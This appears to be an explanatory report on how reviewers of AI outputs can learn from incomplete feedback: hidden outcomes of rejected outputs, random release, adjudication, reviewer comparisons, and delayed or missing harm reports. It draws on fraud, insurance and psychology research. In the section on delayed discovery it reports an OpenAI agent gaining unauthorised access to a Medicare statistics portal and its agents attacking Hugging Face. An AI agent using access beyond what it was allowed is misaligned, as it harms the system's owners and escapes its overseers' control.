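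Participants knew the rules and could in principle have corrected for this, but on average they didn't, and they invested too readily. In a second experiment, Barron and colleagues compared each person's investments with their choices between lotteries with stated odds, to separate mistaken beliefs from a taste for risk. They classified an overwhelming majority of participants as at least partly naive. Simplifying the process reduced the error but didn't eliminate it.

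They also found that replacing a third of the human players with unbiased computer players made naive participants more overoptimistic, because the record of investments looks better when the investors are better. The same thing can happen in review. At the example company, 0.64% of approved outputs do harm, about a third of the 2% rate among all outputs. If the reviewers caught 190 harmful outputs instead of 140, with the same number of false alarms, the rate among approved outputs would drop to 0.11%. The better the reviewers get, the safer the AI looks to anyone who reads only the record of approvals. A manager might decide from that record that the company no longer needs reviewers, and it would then release 200 harmful outputs a month.

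The bias disappeared when the current investor could recognise the features that had persuaded earlier investors. This gives a company another reason to log what each reviewer saw. A new reviewer who reads only decisions and outcomes may attribute safety to the output itself when it came from a colleague's checking.

People sometimes account for selection. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017) found that some participants corrected for it fully, while many stated exactly the beliefs they would have held if the missing information did not exist. In the four experiments of *Selective sampling and inductive inference* (Hayes, Banner and colleagues, 2019), people drew different conclusions from identical evidence depending on why other cases had been left out. Telling reviewers how the cases in their record were selected is therefore worthwhile, but the investment game suggests that an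 explanation alone won't stop everyone from neglecting selection.

### The hot stove effect

Fujikawa notes in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove won't jump on a cold one either, so it never learns that some stoves are safe. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the general problem the "hot stove effect". People repeat what has worked and avoid what has hurt them. They therefore find out when they have overrated something, because they try it again, but they keep underrating the things they wrongly avoid.

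Suppose 5% of an AI agent's bulk deletions do harm, a rate the company can accept. Each of ten reviewers approves four deletions, learns what happened, and stops approving them if any did harm. The chance of at least one harm in four is 18.5% (1 − 0.95⁴), so about two reviewers will stop. One harm in four suggests a rate of 25%, five times the true rate. Because these reviewers will reject every later deletion, they will receive no evidence against their estimate. The other eight have seen no harm and underestimate the risk, but they keep approving deletions and will eventually see some do harm.

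A reviewer doesn't have to stop approving altogether for this to happen. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that it is enough to approve fewer. In his illustration, someone takes two draws from a bell-shaped distribution of payoffs whose average is zero. If the first two draws average above zero, they take ten more, and otherwise only one more. They then average everything they have seen. With k first draws and then h or l more (ten and one in this case), the expected error is

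bias = −σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. For these numbers the bias is −0.14 standard deviations, and 59% of learners end up with an average below zero. A bad start of −1 shrinks only to about −0.67 after one more draw, while an equally good start shrinks to about 0.17 after ten. The bias disappears if h equals l and grows as payoffs become more variable.

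The only mistake anyone in this illustration might be making is ignoring how small the sample is. Denrell therefore also considers Bayesian learners, who take sample size into account. Their beliefs are correct on average, but when payoffs and prior beliefs follow bell curves, most of them still underestimate the alternative. The finding that most learners do this does not carry over to rare harm, because its distribution is very lopsided. In the deletion example, most reviewers start out too trusting, and only the unlucky two remain too suspicious. The hot stove effect is less common when harm is rare, but the few reviewers it affects can keep a wrong belief for as long as they do the job.

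Rich and Gureckis, in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, describe a version of this trap that comes from paying attention to too few features. Suppose deletions do harm only when the records have invoices attached, but a reviewer notices only that they are deletions. After one bad experience, the reviewer rejects all deletions and so never learns that the invoices matter. The first kind of trap shifts the reviewer's criterion for a whole class of outputs. This one also prevents their sensitivity from improving, because they stop seeing the contrasting cases that could teach them to recognize harm.

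The same lack of evidence can affect a reviewer's opinion of the AI system as a whole. *Is your machine better than you?*, by de Véricourt and Gurkan, analyses a person who supervises a machine through a series of high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. If a doctor overrules the machine and skips the biopsy, there is no tissue sample to show which of them was right. According to a summary by ESMT Berlin, where both researchers work, the supervisor's working context can prevent them from learning whether the machine decides better. Someone may therefore keep overriding a good system without any particular dislike of machines. This theoretical result shows how such a pattern could arise, but not how often it does.

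Denrell and March find that the effect weakens when people adapt more slowly, but that slow adaptation has a drawback. If the ten reviewers each waited for 40 results instead of four, each would have less than one chance in 10,000 of seeing a harm rate of 25% or more when the true rate was 5%. But if the true rate were 30%, each would let through about 12 harmful deletions before reacting, instead of one or two.

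## How can anyone know what a rejected output would have done?

Nobody can observe what a rejected output would have done, but a company can estimate how many of its rejections were mistakes. It can let a few rejected outputs take effect, examine some of them more thoroughly, or draw conclusions from other decisions. Some of these methods give the reviewer a verdict on a particular rejection, while others give only the rate of mistaken rejections in a whole group. Nearly all the evidence on these methods comes from payment fraud, health insurance, lending and child protection rather than from the review of AI outputs.

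### Releasing a random share

The most direct method is to override a small random share of rejections and see what happens. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) explains that many online businesses always approve a certain percentage of transactions as a control group, because they can only suspect that a blocked transaction was fraudulent.

Manapat's 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* gives a first-hand account from the payments company Stripe. Stripe trained a model to block payments that were probably fraudulent. A year later it trained a successor on newer data, and the successor looked much worse. Fraudsters had adapted somewhat, but Manapat attributes most of the decline to the first model, which had blocked the payments the second needed to learn from.

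The simplest remedy he describes is to let through 5% of the payments the model would have blocked, chosen at random. Each released payment then represents 20 that the model would have blocked. In his invented example, the model would block 100,000 payments, Stripe releases 5,000 of them, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. That suggests 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent. Another 10,000 frauds got past the model, so it caught about 89% of all fraud (80,000 of 90,000).

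The chance of release doesn't have to be the same for every case. Statisticians call the general method inverse-probability weighting:

estimated catches = Σ yᵢ / pᵢ

The sum runs over the released rejections, yᵢ is 1 if the output did harm and 0 if it didn't, and pᵢ is the output's chance of release. The method works if the company chooses which rejections to release at random, if every rejection has a known chance of release above zero, and if release doesn't alter the outcome. Engineers who knew that a released output had been rejected might watch it closely and repair any damage, which would make the rejection look like a false alarm.

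Manapat suggests releasing more of the borderline cases and very few of the obvious frauds, because the company learns more from the uncertain cases and they cost it less. Suppose reviewers at the example company mark each rejection as doubtful or clear. Of the 430 doubtful rejections, 40 would do harm, as would 100 of the 200 clear ones. If the company releases 10% of the doubtful rejections and 1% of the clear ones, it should expect about five harms, compared with 14 if it released 10% of everything. But each released clear case has a weight of 100, and the company releases only two a month, so the estimated number of catches is about 40, 140 or 240, depending on whether none, one or both do harm. Stripe had this problem when it tracked its model's performance over a rolling 90 days. The figures jumped whenever a single heavily weighted payment entered or left the window.

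Repeated attempts are another problem because they are not independent. A fraudster whose card is declined tries again, so Manapat recommends releasing or blocking all attempts in a payment session together. If an AI agent resubmits a rejected action ten times and each attempt has a 5% chance of release, the action has about a 40% chance of getting through (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The company should therefore make one random release decision for the whole task.

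At Stripe, a model did the blocking. *Discriminative Data-driven Self-adaptive Fraud Control Decision System with Incomplete Information* (2018) describes a field test at Microsoft that is closer to AI review because people made some of the decisions. In a sample of no more than 3% of one unit's transactions, Microsoft recorded every final rejection and then approved the transaction anyway. The outcomes, which took up to 12 weeks to arrive, showed that the human reviewers had rejected too many legitimate transactions. Three experimental decision systems learned this from the data and sent 64% to 93% fewer transactions to people. Random release can therefore expose reviewers' false alarms, although in this case the feedback went to the software.

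If the example company released 63 of its 630 monthly rejections at random, about 14 would do harm, mostly to customers who had not agreed to the experiment. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) offers ways to explore every group of rejected cases while capping the share of wrong approvals. A cap limits the number of harms but not their severity, so random release is suitable only when the possible harm is minor and reversible.

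### Judging a random sample again

Adjudication is a later, more thorough judgement of whether an output was harmful, made without letting it take effect. The company could draw the same 63 rejections at random and give them to specialists with more time and better information than the original reviewers had. The specialists should find about 14 catches and 49 false alarms, so the estimated share of catches is 22%. The margin of error is

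1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78 / 63) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percentage points either way. Among all 630 rejections, that means somewhere between about 75 and 205 catches. With 60 misses, the reviewers catch between 56% and 77% of harmful outputs. The range is wide, but it rules out both the belief that nearly all rejections prevent harm and the belief that hardly any do.

Reviewers can also learn from it. Each of the ten would see the outcomes of about six of their own rejections every month, typically one or two catches and five false alarms. Over a year, each reviewer would see about 76, enough to estimate their share of catches to within 9 or 10 percentage points.

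The US government has used this method on a larger scale. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurers' plans that provide publicly funded health cover, mostly to older people, and doctors must ask them to authorise some treatments in advance. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) drew a random sample of 250 requests that 15 large insurers had denied in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and physicians examined the medical records in some cases. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* reports that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The reviewers judged whether the insurers had followed the rules, so the figure doesn't show how many patients would have been better off with the treatment.

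The main weakness of adjudication is that adjudicators make mistakes as well. Tocker (2022), in *Virtual Control Group*, a paper from Meta, calls manual labelling of fraud extremely noisy. Suppose the company's specialists are right about 90% of harmful outputs and 90% of harmless ones. They would correctly identify 12.6 of the 14 catches on average, but would also mistake 4.9 of the 49 false alarms for catches. The estimate would rise from 22% to 28%, and a larger sample would only make the company more confident in the wrong number. If it knows the specialists' error rates, it can correct for them:

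true share = (observed share − 0.10) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = (0.278 − 0.10) / 0.80 ≈ 0.22

It could measure those error rates by having the specialists judge planted test items, or approved outputs whose results it already knows, although both may be easier to judge than the rejected outputs.

The sample also has to be random, even if a company would rather spend its specialists' time on the cases that look most interesting. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong characteristics of fraud. It recommends choosing claims at random, with a probability proportional to how suspicious they look, so that some less suspicious ones get checked. The company could do the same with doubtful rejections and weight the results as it would in random release.

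### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

Reviewers disagree, and the company can learn from their disagreements without releasing or re-examining anything. If two reviewers receive outputs at random, each gets roughly the same share of harmful ones. Suppose two of the company's reviewers have about the same sensitivity but different criteria:

| | Approved | Misses | Rejected | Catches (not visible) |
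|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer | 970 | 9 | 30 | 11 |
| Strict reviewer | 900 | 4 | 100 | 16 |

The lenient reviewer approved 70 more outputs, and five more did harm. If the strict reviewer rejects everything the lenient one would, about 7% of the outputs they disagree on are harmful (5 of 70). The strict reviewer's extra caution therefore prevents five harms but also blocks 65 harmless outputs. The company can tell the strict reviewer this even though it doesn't know which rejections were mistakes.

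Economists call this kind of comparison an instrumental-variable method. The instrument is something that changes the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome, in this case the reviewer who happens to receive the output. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, set out three conditions, which in AI review would mean the following:

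- Relevance: the reviewers really do decide differently.
- Independence: who gets an output has nothing to do with how dangerous it is. A company that sends difficult cases to its best reviewer breaks this condition.
- Exclusion: the reviewer affects the recorded outcome only by approving or rejecting. A lenient reviewer who approves risky outputs but then keeps an eye on them breaks this one.

These conditions are not enough to estimate the rate of harm among all outputs. Chen and colleagues give a formula for that rate, which the company would apply within groups of outputs that look alike in its records:

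P(harm) = Cov(DY, Z) / Cov(D, Z)

D is 1 for an approval, Y is 1 if the output did harm, Z identifies the reviewer, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. With two reviewers, the formula reduces to the extra harms divided by the extra approvals, again 5/70, or 7%. Here, however, the 7% is meant to estimate the rate for all outputs, which is actually 2%. The formula is correct only if the gap between the reviewers' approval rates is unrelated to how likely an output is to do harm. That condition fails here because reviewers seldom disagree about obviously safe outputs. Chen and colleagues call the assumptions behind exact estimates overly strong.

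They also derive ranges that don't require the last assumption. The lenient reviewer's results put the overall rate of harm between 0.9% (if none of the 30 rejections was harmful) and 3.9% (if all were). The strict reviewer's results put it between 0.4% and 10.4%. Both reviewers handled the same mix of outputs, so the true rate should lie in both ranges, between 0.9% and 3.9%. Most of the information comes from the most lenient reviewer, and the resulting range is about half as wide as the one the company could calculate from its combined approvals (0.6% to 6.9%).

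None of these figures includes a margin of error, which matters when the counts are this small. The difference between nine misses and four could easily be luck. A full year of similar results would give 108 misses against 48, and the 7% would then have a margin of error of about three percentage points. Unreported harm is harder to deal with. If customers reported only one miss in five, the 7% would fall to 1.4%, and the strict reviewer would look far too cautious.

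### Appeals and resubmissions

When the company rejects a harmless output, the person who wanted it may appeal. Each successful appeal gives the reviewer a specific case to learn from, but appeals are not a random sample of rejections. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of denials that year, and insurers partly or fully overturned 80.7% of those. We can't assume that the same share of all denials was wrong.

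The inspector general's random sample shows how misleading that could be. In 2019, the year of the sample, people appealed 7.5% of denials, and KFF reports that the share overturned was similar to the 83% recorded in 2022. In the random sample, the inspector general found that only 13% of denied requests should have been approved. Some of the gap is probably because people appeal when they have a strong case. But an appeal can also bring in new documents, and the insurers and the inspector general may have applied different standards, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of who appeals alone.

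Even if every appeal in 2019 reached the right answer, we could learn little from them about the denials that no one appealed. About 6% of all denials were wrong and overturned (0.075 × 0.83), and about 1% were upheld. The share of wrong denials could therefore be anywhere between 6% and 99%. In AI review, the lack of an appeal is even harder to interpret, because a customer may not know that an AI system proposed something for them and a reviewer stopped it.

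A resubmission is a second attempt at a rejected output, usually in a modified form. If an agent proposes to delete 4,000 records, the reviewer refuses, and the agent then deletes 3,000 without trouble, the refusal may still have been right, because the other 1,000 may have been the ones with invoices attached. Tax and colleagues note that fraudsters whose attempts fail are likely to change their method until one works, so an eventual approval can also mean that a harmful output is now better disguised. A resubmission is good evidence about the original only when the output is identical and circumstances have not changed.

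### Replaying the action in a sandbox

The company can test some rejected actions in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real system. There it restores the customer database as it stood when the agent proposed the deletion, runs the deletion, and checks whether anything important has disappeared. Unlike an adjudicator's opinion, the result shows the action's immediate technical effects. It can also be good feedback, because the reviewer can see exactly which invoices would have been deleted.

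Testing a rejected output on a copy of the system works only if the copy behaves like the original in every way that affects the harm. It is easier to reproduce a database than a customer's reaction to an insulting email. Even with a database, a check one minute later might miss damage that appears only when another program prepares the monthly accounts.

A company can test its sandbox on approved actions, whose real results it eventually learns. Suppose the sandbox reveals damage in half of the approved actions that proved harmful and never raises a false alarm. If 22% of rejected actions would have done harm, then telling reviewers that an action was safe because it replayed without damage would be wrong about one time in eight. There seems to be no published study of how well sandbox replay predicts the real consequences of agents' rejected actions, so each company would have to run this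 test itself.

Unlike a sandbox, a simulator also models the people and other systems involved. *PixSim* (2026), which simulates fraud in instant payments, illustrates two difficulties. First, making fraud more common in the simulation, to provide more of it to study, inflated the share of accounts already flagged for fraud by 50 to 135 times, even though the structure of the fraud rings stayed within 5% of the full-scale version. The developers noticed this and trained their fraud detector at full scale. Second, about 40% of victims' transfers at full scale went to an already flagged account, and the paper acknowledges that there is no public figure to compare this with. A simulator can thus give precise answers even when there is no real data to check them against.

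### Inferring outcomes from similar cases

Without a control group, reviewers can assume that a rejected output would have turned out like the approved outputs most similar to it. Tocker developed this approach for fraud controls because control groups let bad activity in and because regulations or product design sometimes rule them out. One version predicts how risky each blocked transaction was, finds the ten approved transactions with the closest predictions, and uses their actual fraud rate as the estimate. Tocker tested it on a public set of 284,807 card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent, using invented blocking rules so the true outcomes were known. The estimated fraud rate among blocked transactions was off by about three percentage points on average.

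This might not work as well for human reviewers. An automated rule blocks transactions using recorded signals. A reviewer may reject an output because of customer history that isn't in the log, and approved outputs that look the same in the log would then be safer than the rejected one. Even in Tocker's simulations, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true answer only 76% of the time when the model of fraud was wrong. Lenders have long used similar techniques to guess how rejected applicants would have repaid. A French review of these techniques, *Evaluation de Techniques de Traitement des Refusés pour l'Octroi de Crédit*, concludes that only using a representative control group is theoretically valid, which again requires random release.

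Matching and weighting both fail when reviewers never approve a certain kind of output, because there are no similar approved outputs to compare it with. For these cases, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes that if nearly all experts would make the same decision, the prediction behind that decision can be treated as the outcome.

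The researchers tested the idea on the first referral for each of 47,305 children in records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and the records show whether a child later went into care only for the referrals they investigated. The researchers trained a model to predict the workers' decisions. If it gave a referral less than a 5% chance of investigation, they recorded that the child would not have gone into care. This made almost no difference to performance on the real data, where the model could seldom predict a decision not to investigate with that much confidence. It helped a lot on partly artificial data, but the researchers had constructed the labels in that data so that confident decisions not to investigate were always correct.

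The method therefore depends on an assumption that the experiment couldn't test. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues extend the method to records in which only one expert assessed each case. They check whether an apparent consensus comes from many experts or just one or two. They warn that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief, and that no one can tell from the recorded outcomes alone whether they do.

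This makes agreement a poor source of feedback. If all ten reviewers follow the mistaken rule about hesitant outputs, the method records every such output as harmful. The company then tells the reviewers that they were right each time, which would look to them like evidence for the rule.

### Reporting a range

When none of these assumptions is believable, the company can still report the lowest and highest figures that fit what it knows. With 60 known misses and 630 rejections of unknown quality, its reviewers catch between 0% and 91% of harmful outputs. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) explain that replacing such a range with a single estimate by weighting requires two conditions. The records must contain everything that links the missing outcomes to the decisions, and every kind of case must have had some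 chance of approval. Random release meets both conditions by design, but ordinary human review may meet neither.

A range can be enough to make a decision. Suppose a miss costs $1,000 and a false alarm costs $10. Leaving aside the reviewers' wages, rejecting the 630 outputs is worthwhile if at least seven of them would have done harm. The range from the adjudicated sample is enough to decide this because its lower limit is about 75, whereas a range that starts at zero is not. If a miss cost only $40, the break-even point would be 126 harmful outputs, and the same sample would not be enough to decide. The company could then adjudicate more cases, knowing how much precision it needs.

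Older decisions can also narrow the range. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* shows how to use the outcomes of cases that an earlier policy accepted and the current one rejects, provided the link between a case's features and its outcome has changed only a limited amount. If the company began rejecting bulk deletions in June, the outcomes of those it approved in May indicate what the June ones might have done. The May outcomes are no longer a reliable guide if the developer replaced the model in between.

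### Matching the method to the harm

Before choosing a method, someone has to judge how bad the worst plausible result of releasing a rejected output would be. They can start from the reviewer's stated reason for rejecting it. If the output is a badly formatted report or a clumsy product description, the company can release a random few like it, set a monthly limit on the damage, and stop early if it reaches the limit. Before releasing any, it should confirm that it can undo the damage, since a deletion is reversible only if the backup works.

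Deleted records and faulty code can be expensive, but much of the damage shows up in a copy of the system. The company can run a random sample of the outputs rejected for these risks in a sandbox. It can then give the ones that cause no problems there to an adjudicator, who can look for effects that the sandbox doesn't reproduce.

If a mistake could injure someone, make them lose their home or expose their medical records, the company should not release any rejected outputs. It can instead have several specialists independently adjudicate a sample, and compare its reviewers using decisions they would have made anyway. A random sample is a poor choice for the very worst outcomes. If three of the month's 630 rejections would have been catastrophic, a 10% sample would miss all three about 73% of the time. The company should therefore adjudicate every rejection in which a reviewer suspected that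 kind of harm.

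## How do delay, missing reports and rare harms limit learning?

Delay makes it harder for reviewers to connect an outcome with what they saw when they decided. It also distorts the record, because a company that counts every approval without a complaint as safe will include some whose harm hasn't surfaced yet. Some harms never surface, and when harmful outputs are rare, even a careless reviewer can go a month without hearing of one. The evidence comes from other settings, namely laboratory learning tasks, online advertising, medicine and airport security.

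### Learning from late feedback

In the best-known experiments on delay, people wait only seconds. Maddox, Ashby and Bohil (2003), in *Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, had people sort striped patches into two categories and told them after each answer whether they were right. The patches varied in the width and angle of their stripes. In one version, people could use a simple rule, such as "narrow stripes belong to A". In the other, they had to combine width and angle in a way that is hard to put into words. Some people got feedback after half a second, others after 2.5, 5 or 10 seconds.

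On the task with a rule that is hard to put into words, people improved with practice when feedback came after half a second and showed no sign of learning when it came later. People learning a simple rule did equally well with delays of up to ten seconds. Valentin, Maddox and Ashby (2014), in *A computational model of the temporal dynamics of plasticity in procedural learning*, attribute the difference to two kinds of memory. People can hold a simple verbal rule in mind until the feedback arrives. Learning the harder-to-describe rule requires the brain's response to the feedback to overlap with its response to the image, and the response to the image fades within seconds.

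The size of the effect depends on the procedure. During the wait, the researchers showed a similar image so that participants couldn't keep picturing the one they had judged. In a later experiment that Valentin and colleagues cite, showing a dissimilar image instead reduced the loss of accuracy from 20% to 10%. Telling people the correct category, rather than only that they were wrong, also reduced the loss.

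Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, withheld feedback until people had given six answers. When the categories were hard to describe in words, final accuracy was 82% with immediate feedback and 71% with deferred feedback. When a one-feature rule defined the categories, the scores were 85% and 84%. The researchers excluded participants who had not learned the task, including eight of the 24 in the group that scored 71%, so deferring feedback probably harmed learning more than these scores show.

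Delayed feedback can impair learning even when people can put the rule into words. In one experiment with a two-part rule ("short, upright lines belong in A"), delaying feedback reduced accuracy from 82% to 74%. With a different set of images, the drop was only three or four percentage points and not statistically significant. *Criterial Noise Effects on Rule-Based Category Learning* (Ell, Ing and Maddox, 2009) found that delay harmed rule learning only when the task made heavy demands on working memory.

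Deferring feedback also removed some of the information in it. Participants heard a high tone for each correct answer in the batch and then a low tone for each error, so they couldn't tell which answers had been wrong. A company does the same if it tells a reviewer that two of last month's approvals did harm but doesn't say which. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from not knowing which answers were wrong, rather than from the delay. *Deferred feedback sharply dissociates implicit and explicit category learning* (Smith, Boomer and colleagues), the study that Edmunds and colleagues set out to replicate, reports that people resorted to verbal rules that suited the task poorly. Edmunds and colleagues doubt that researchers can reliably infer such strategies from people's answers.

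If these results extend to delays of weeks, reviewers who get feedback late will learn mainly rules they can put into words. For example, a reviewer could learn in August, from a deletion in June, to check whether records have invoices attached. An experienced programmer's sense that a piece of code looks wrong may need much faster feedback. This is a large extrapolation from experiments on striped patches, none of which tested it.

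### Acting before the results arrive

Delay causes a different problem when people have to keep making decisions while they wait. In *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, Sterman had 49 people, including MIT students, economists and company presidents, manage the capital-goods industry in a simulated economy. They decided how much production capacity to order in each of 36 periods, and each order arrived after a delay. The screen displayed every figure at all times, and the only outside change was one 10% rise in demand.

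The score was the average gap between the capacity participants had and the capacity they needed. The best possible score was 19, and the average was 591, or 31 times as high. Without one extreme participant, the average was still about 23 times the best possible score. Only four of the 49 restored a steady balance before the end. Typically, people saw a shortage and ordered more capacity, then ordered more when the shortage persisted, although enough was already on its way. When it all arrived, they had several times what they needed and stopped ordering. Sterman fitted a statistical model to their orders and found a statistically significant adjustment for capacity already on order in only 22 of the 49 cases.

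The task was hard partly because of the delay and partly because each order for capacity also added to demand. Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, varied the strength and the delay of such side effects separately. Stronger side effects worsened control, but he could not show that the length of the delay had any effect. Diehl and Sterman (1995), in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, used an inventory task and found that both longer delays and stronger side effects made performance worse.

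Delay can also change which lessons people learn. Rahmandad and Gary (2020), in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, ran two experiments with a simulated service firm. Longer delays led participants, including experienced managers, towards strategies that produced quick results, even when other strategies were better. Delay and uncertainty also led people to stick with the strategy they initially believed in. Compared with other participants, managers were more confident in their initial beliefs and did worse when those beliefs didn't fit the task.

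Reviewers may face a similar imbalance, because a customer whose request the company has blocked can complain within the hour, while the damage from a miss may take months to appear. A reviewer who learns mainly from complaints will become more willing to approve requests. Experienced reviewers with firm ideas about what harm looks like may be especially slow to change them.

### Counting harms that have not surfaced

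Only some harms are visible at any given date:

visible harms = misses × share ever reported × share of those reports received by time t

Suppose people eventually report half of the example company's 60 monthly misses, and 40% of those reports have arrived by the end of the month. The company then sees 60 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12 harms, a fifth of the true number. If a further 40% of the outstanding reports arrive each month, the count for the same 60 misses grows like this:

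| Time since start of the month | Share of eventual reports received | Visible harms | Apparent rate of harm among approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 40% | 12 | 0.13% |
| 2 months | 64% | 19 | 0.20% |
| 3 months | 78% | 24 | 0.25% |
| 6 months | 95% | 29 | 0.31% |
| *All 60 misses* | | *60* | *0.64%* |

This makes recent months look safer than older ones. A chart drawn at the end of June will show 29 harms for January's approvals and 12 for June's, although the reviewers missed 60 each month. A manager who introduced a training course in May might take credit for the drop. A fair comparison uses months of the same age, such as June's harms as of the end of June and January's as of the end of January.

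At the end of any month, the company also has a backlog of about 45 reports of harm from past approvals that have yet to arrive, much like the capacity that Sterman's participants had ordered and forgotten. Suppose the reviewers halve their misses from 1 July. In July the company will still receive 18 reports about earlier approvals, plus six about July's own, which makes 24 instead of the usual 30. Reports will have fallen by only 20% even though misses have fallen by 50%. A manager who didn't know about the backlog might decide that the change had mostly failed and order the reviewers to be stricter still.

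An AI agent's unauthorised actions can go undiscovered for weeks. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the company's account and press reports, says OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, about eight weeks later. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access, in an email to a public inbox. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), government systems had not detected the breach, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Neither account describes a person approving the agent's action, so the case is evidence of slow discovery but not of a reviewer's mistake.

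OpenAI found the Medicare access while re-examining earlier training and evaluation activity after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The access might otherwise have stayed hidden for longer. Some harms are therefore discovered only when someone reviews past activity, perhaps for an unrelated reason.

### Estimating the reports still to come

Advertisers have studied the same counting problem in estimating what share of people who click on an ad later buy something. Someone who clicked an hour ago may buy tomorrow, so counting everyone who hasn't bought yet as a non-buyer underestimates the share. For a company that reviews AI outputs, an approval corresponds to the click and a reported harm corresponds to the purchase.

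Olivier Chapelle's 2014 paper *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising* treats the cases without a purchase as a mixture of people who will never buy and people who haven't bought yet. Applied to approvals, the idea is

P(no report by age a) = (1 − q) + q × [1 − F(a)]

where q is the chance that an approved output will ever lead to a report, and F(a) is the share of eventual reports that arrive by age a. Chapelle assumes a particular shape for F, the exponential curve, in which a fixed proportion of the outstanding reports arrives in each period. The table above follows this curve. A computer then searches for the values of q and the speed of reporting that make the observed reports and delays most probable. Both can vary with the features of the case.

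In the example, the company would find that q is about 0.32% and that F is 40% after one month. Each of the 9,358 approvals without a report then has a 0.19% chance of getting one later. That adds 18 expected harms to the 12 already visible, for a total of 30.

In *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, Yasui and Fujita (2020) instead use weights to correct the problem. In the company's case, each visible harm would count as 2.5 harms (1/0.4), and each silent approval as slightly less than one safe approval. They report that their method outperformed an existing one in offline and online tests.

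These methods can correct for late reports but not for harms that nobody ever reports. The company's estimate rises from 12 to 30 misses but no further, because the other 30 are never reported and so are indistinguishable from safe approvals in the model's data.

Even the estimate of 30 depends on knowing how long reports take to arrive. *Display advertising* (2017) notes that Chapelle's estimator is accurate when the model is correctly specified. If most reports arrive within three months but an annual audit brings in another batch in December, an exponential curve will miss the second batch. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) does not assume a particular curve. But a company that began keeping records six months ago has no data on year-long delays, and no choice of curve can replace that data. Delays are even harder to estimate when harms are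 discovered by chance, as in the Medicare case, because many old harms can surface together when someone looks.

### Who reports, and what they report

A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee complete reporting. Since 2004, Denmark has required hospital staff to report incidents that harmed patients or could have. Henriksen, Nielsen and colleagues (2017), in *Medication errors involving anticoagulants*, examined 147 reports about blood thinners from the national database and still assume some under-reporting. They cite a US comparison in which the regulator received reports of only about a third of the major bleeds expected among patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Warfarin can cause bleeds even when no one makes an error, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many errors go unreported.

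The reports that did exist were often of little use for teaching. In 82 of the 147 cases (56%), the reports didn't give the patient's outcome, so three specialists had to judge how serious the harm could have been. Doctors made 115 of the errors while prescribing, but almost none of the reports identified the prescriber. A hospital could learn from this database that discharge is a risky time, but could rarely use it to tell a particular doctor how a prescription had turned out.

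Reporting also depends on the type of harm. Suppose 20 of the company's 60 misses are severe and 40 are minor, and people report severe harm more often and sooner:

| | Actual misses | Ever reported | Visible after one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 20 | 16 | 9.6 |
| Minor | 40 | 14 | 2.4 |
| Total | 60 | 30 | 12 |

The total is the same as before, but 80% of the visible harms are severe, compared with a third of all misses. If the company multiplies all visible harms by five to correct the total, it will infer 48 severe misses and 12 minor ones. It needs a separate correction for each type. Reviewers will also see few examples of minor harm, so they will have little chance to learn to recognize it.

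Feedback also misleads reviewers when some victims are more likely to complain than others. A business customer with an account manager knows whom to call, unlike a person who never learned that an AI system had handled their application. If both groups are harmed equally but only the businesses complain, reviewers will become careful with outputs that affect businesses and relaxed about the rest. The company could also appear safer by moving into a market where customers don't know how to complain.

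To find out what share of misses people report, the company needs evidence other than reports. It can have specialists re-examine a random sample of approvals, as it might do with rejections, but this is much harder because misses are rare. A sample of 1,000 approvals should contain about six misses. If the specialists found exactly six, the 95% range for misses in the whole month would run from about 20 to about 120. Even a small error rate among the specialists would also cause many false alarms. If they misjudged 10% of harmless outputs, they would wrongly flag about 99, so roughly 95% of the outputs they flagged would be harmless. The company would have to investigate every flagged output again before telling any reviewer about a miss.

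### What a month without bad news means

Each of the company's ten reviewers misses six harmful outputs a month. If one miss in five is visible by the end of the month, a reviewer can expect to hear about 1.2. For rare and independent events, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of hearing about none:

P(none) = e^(−m)

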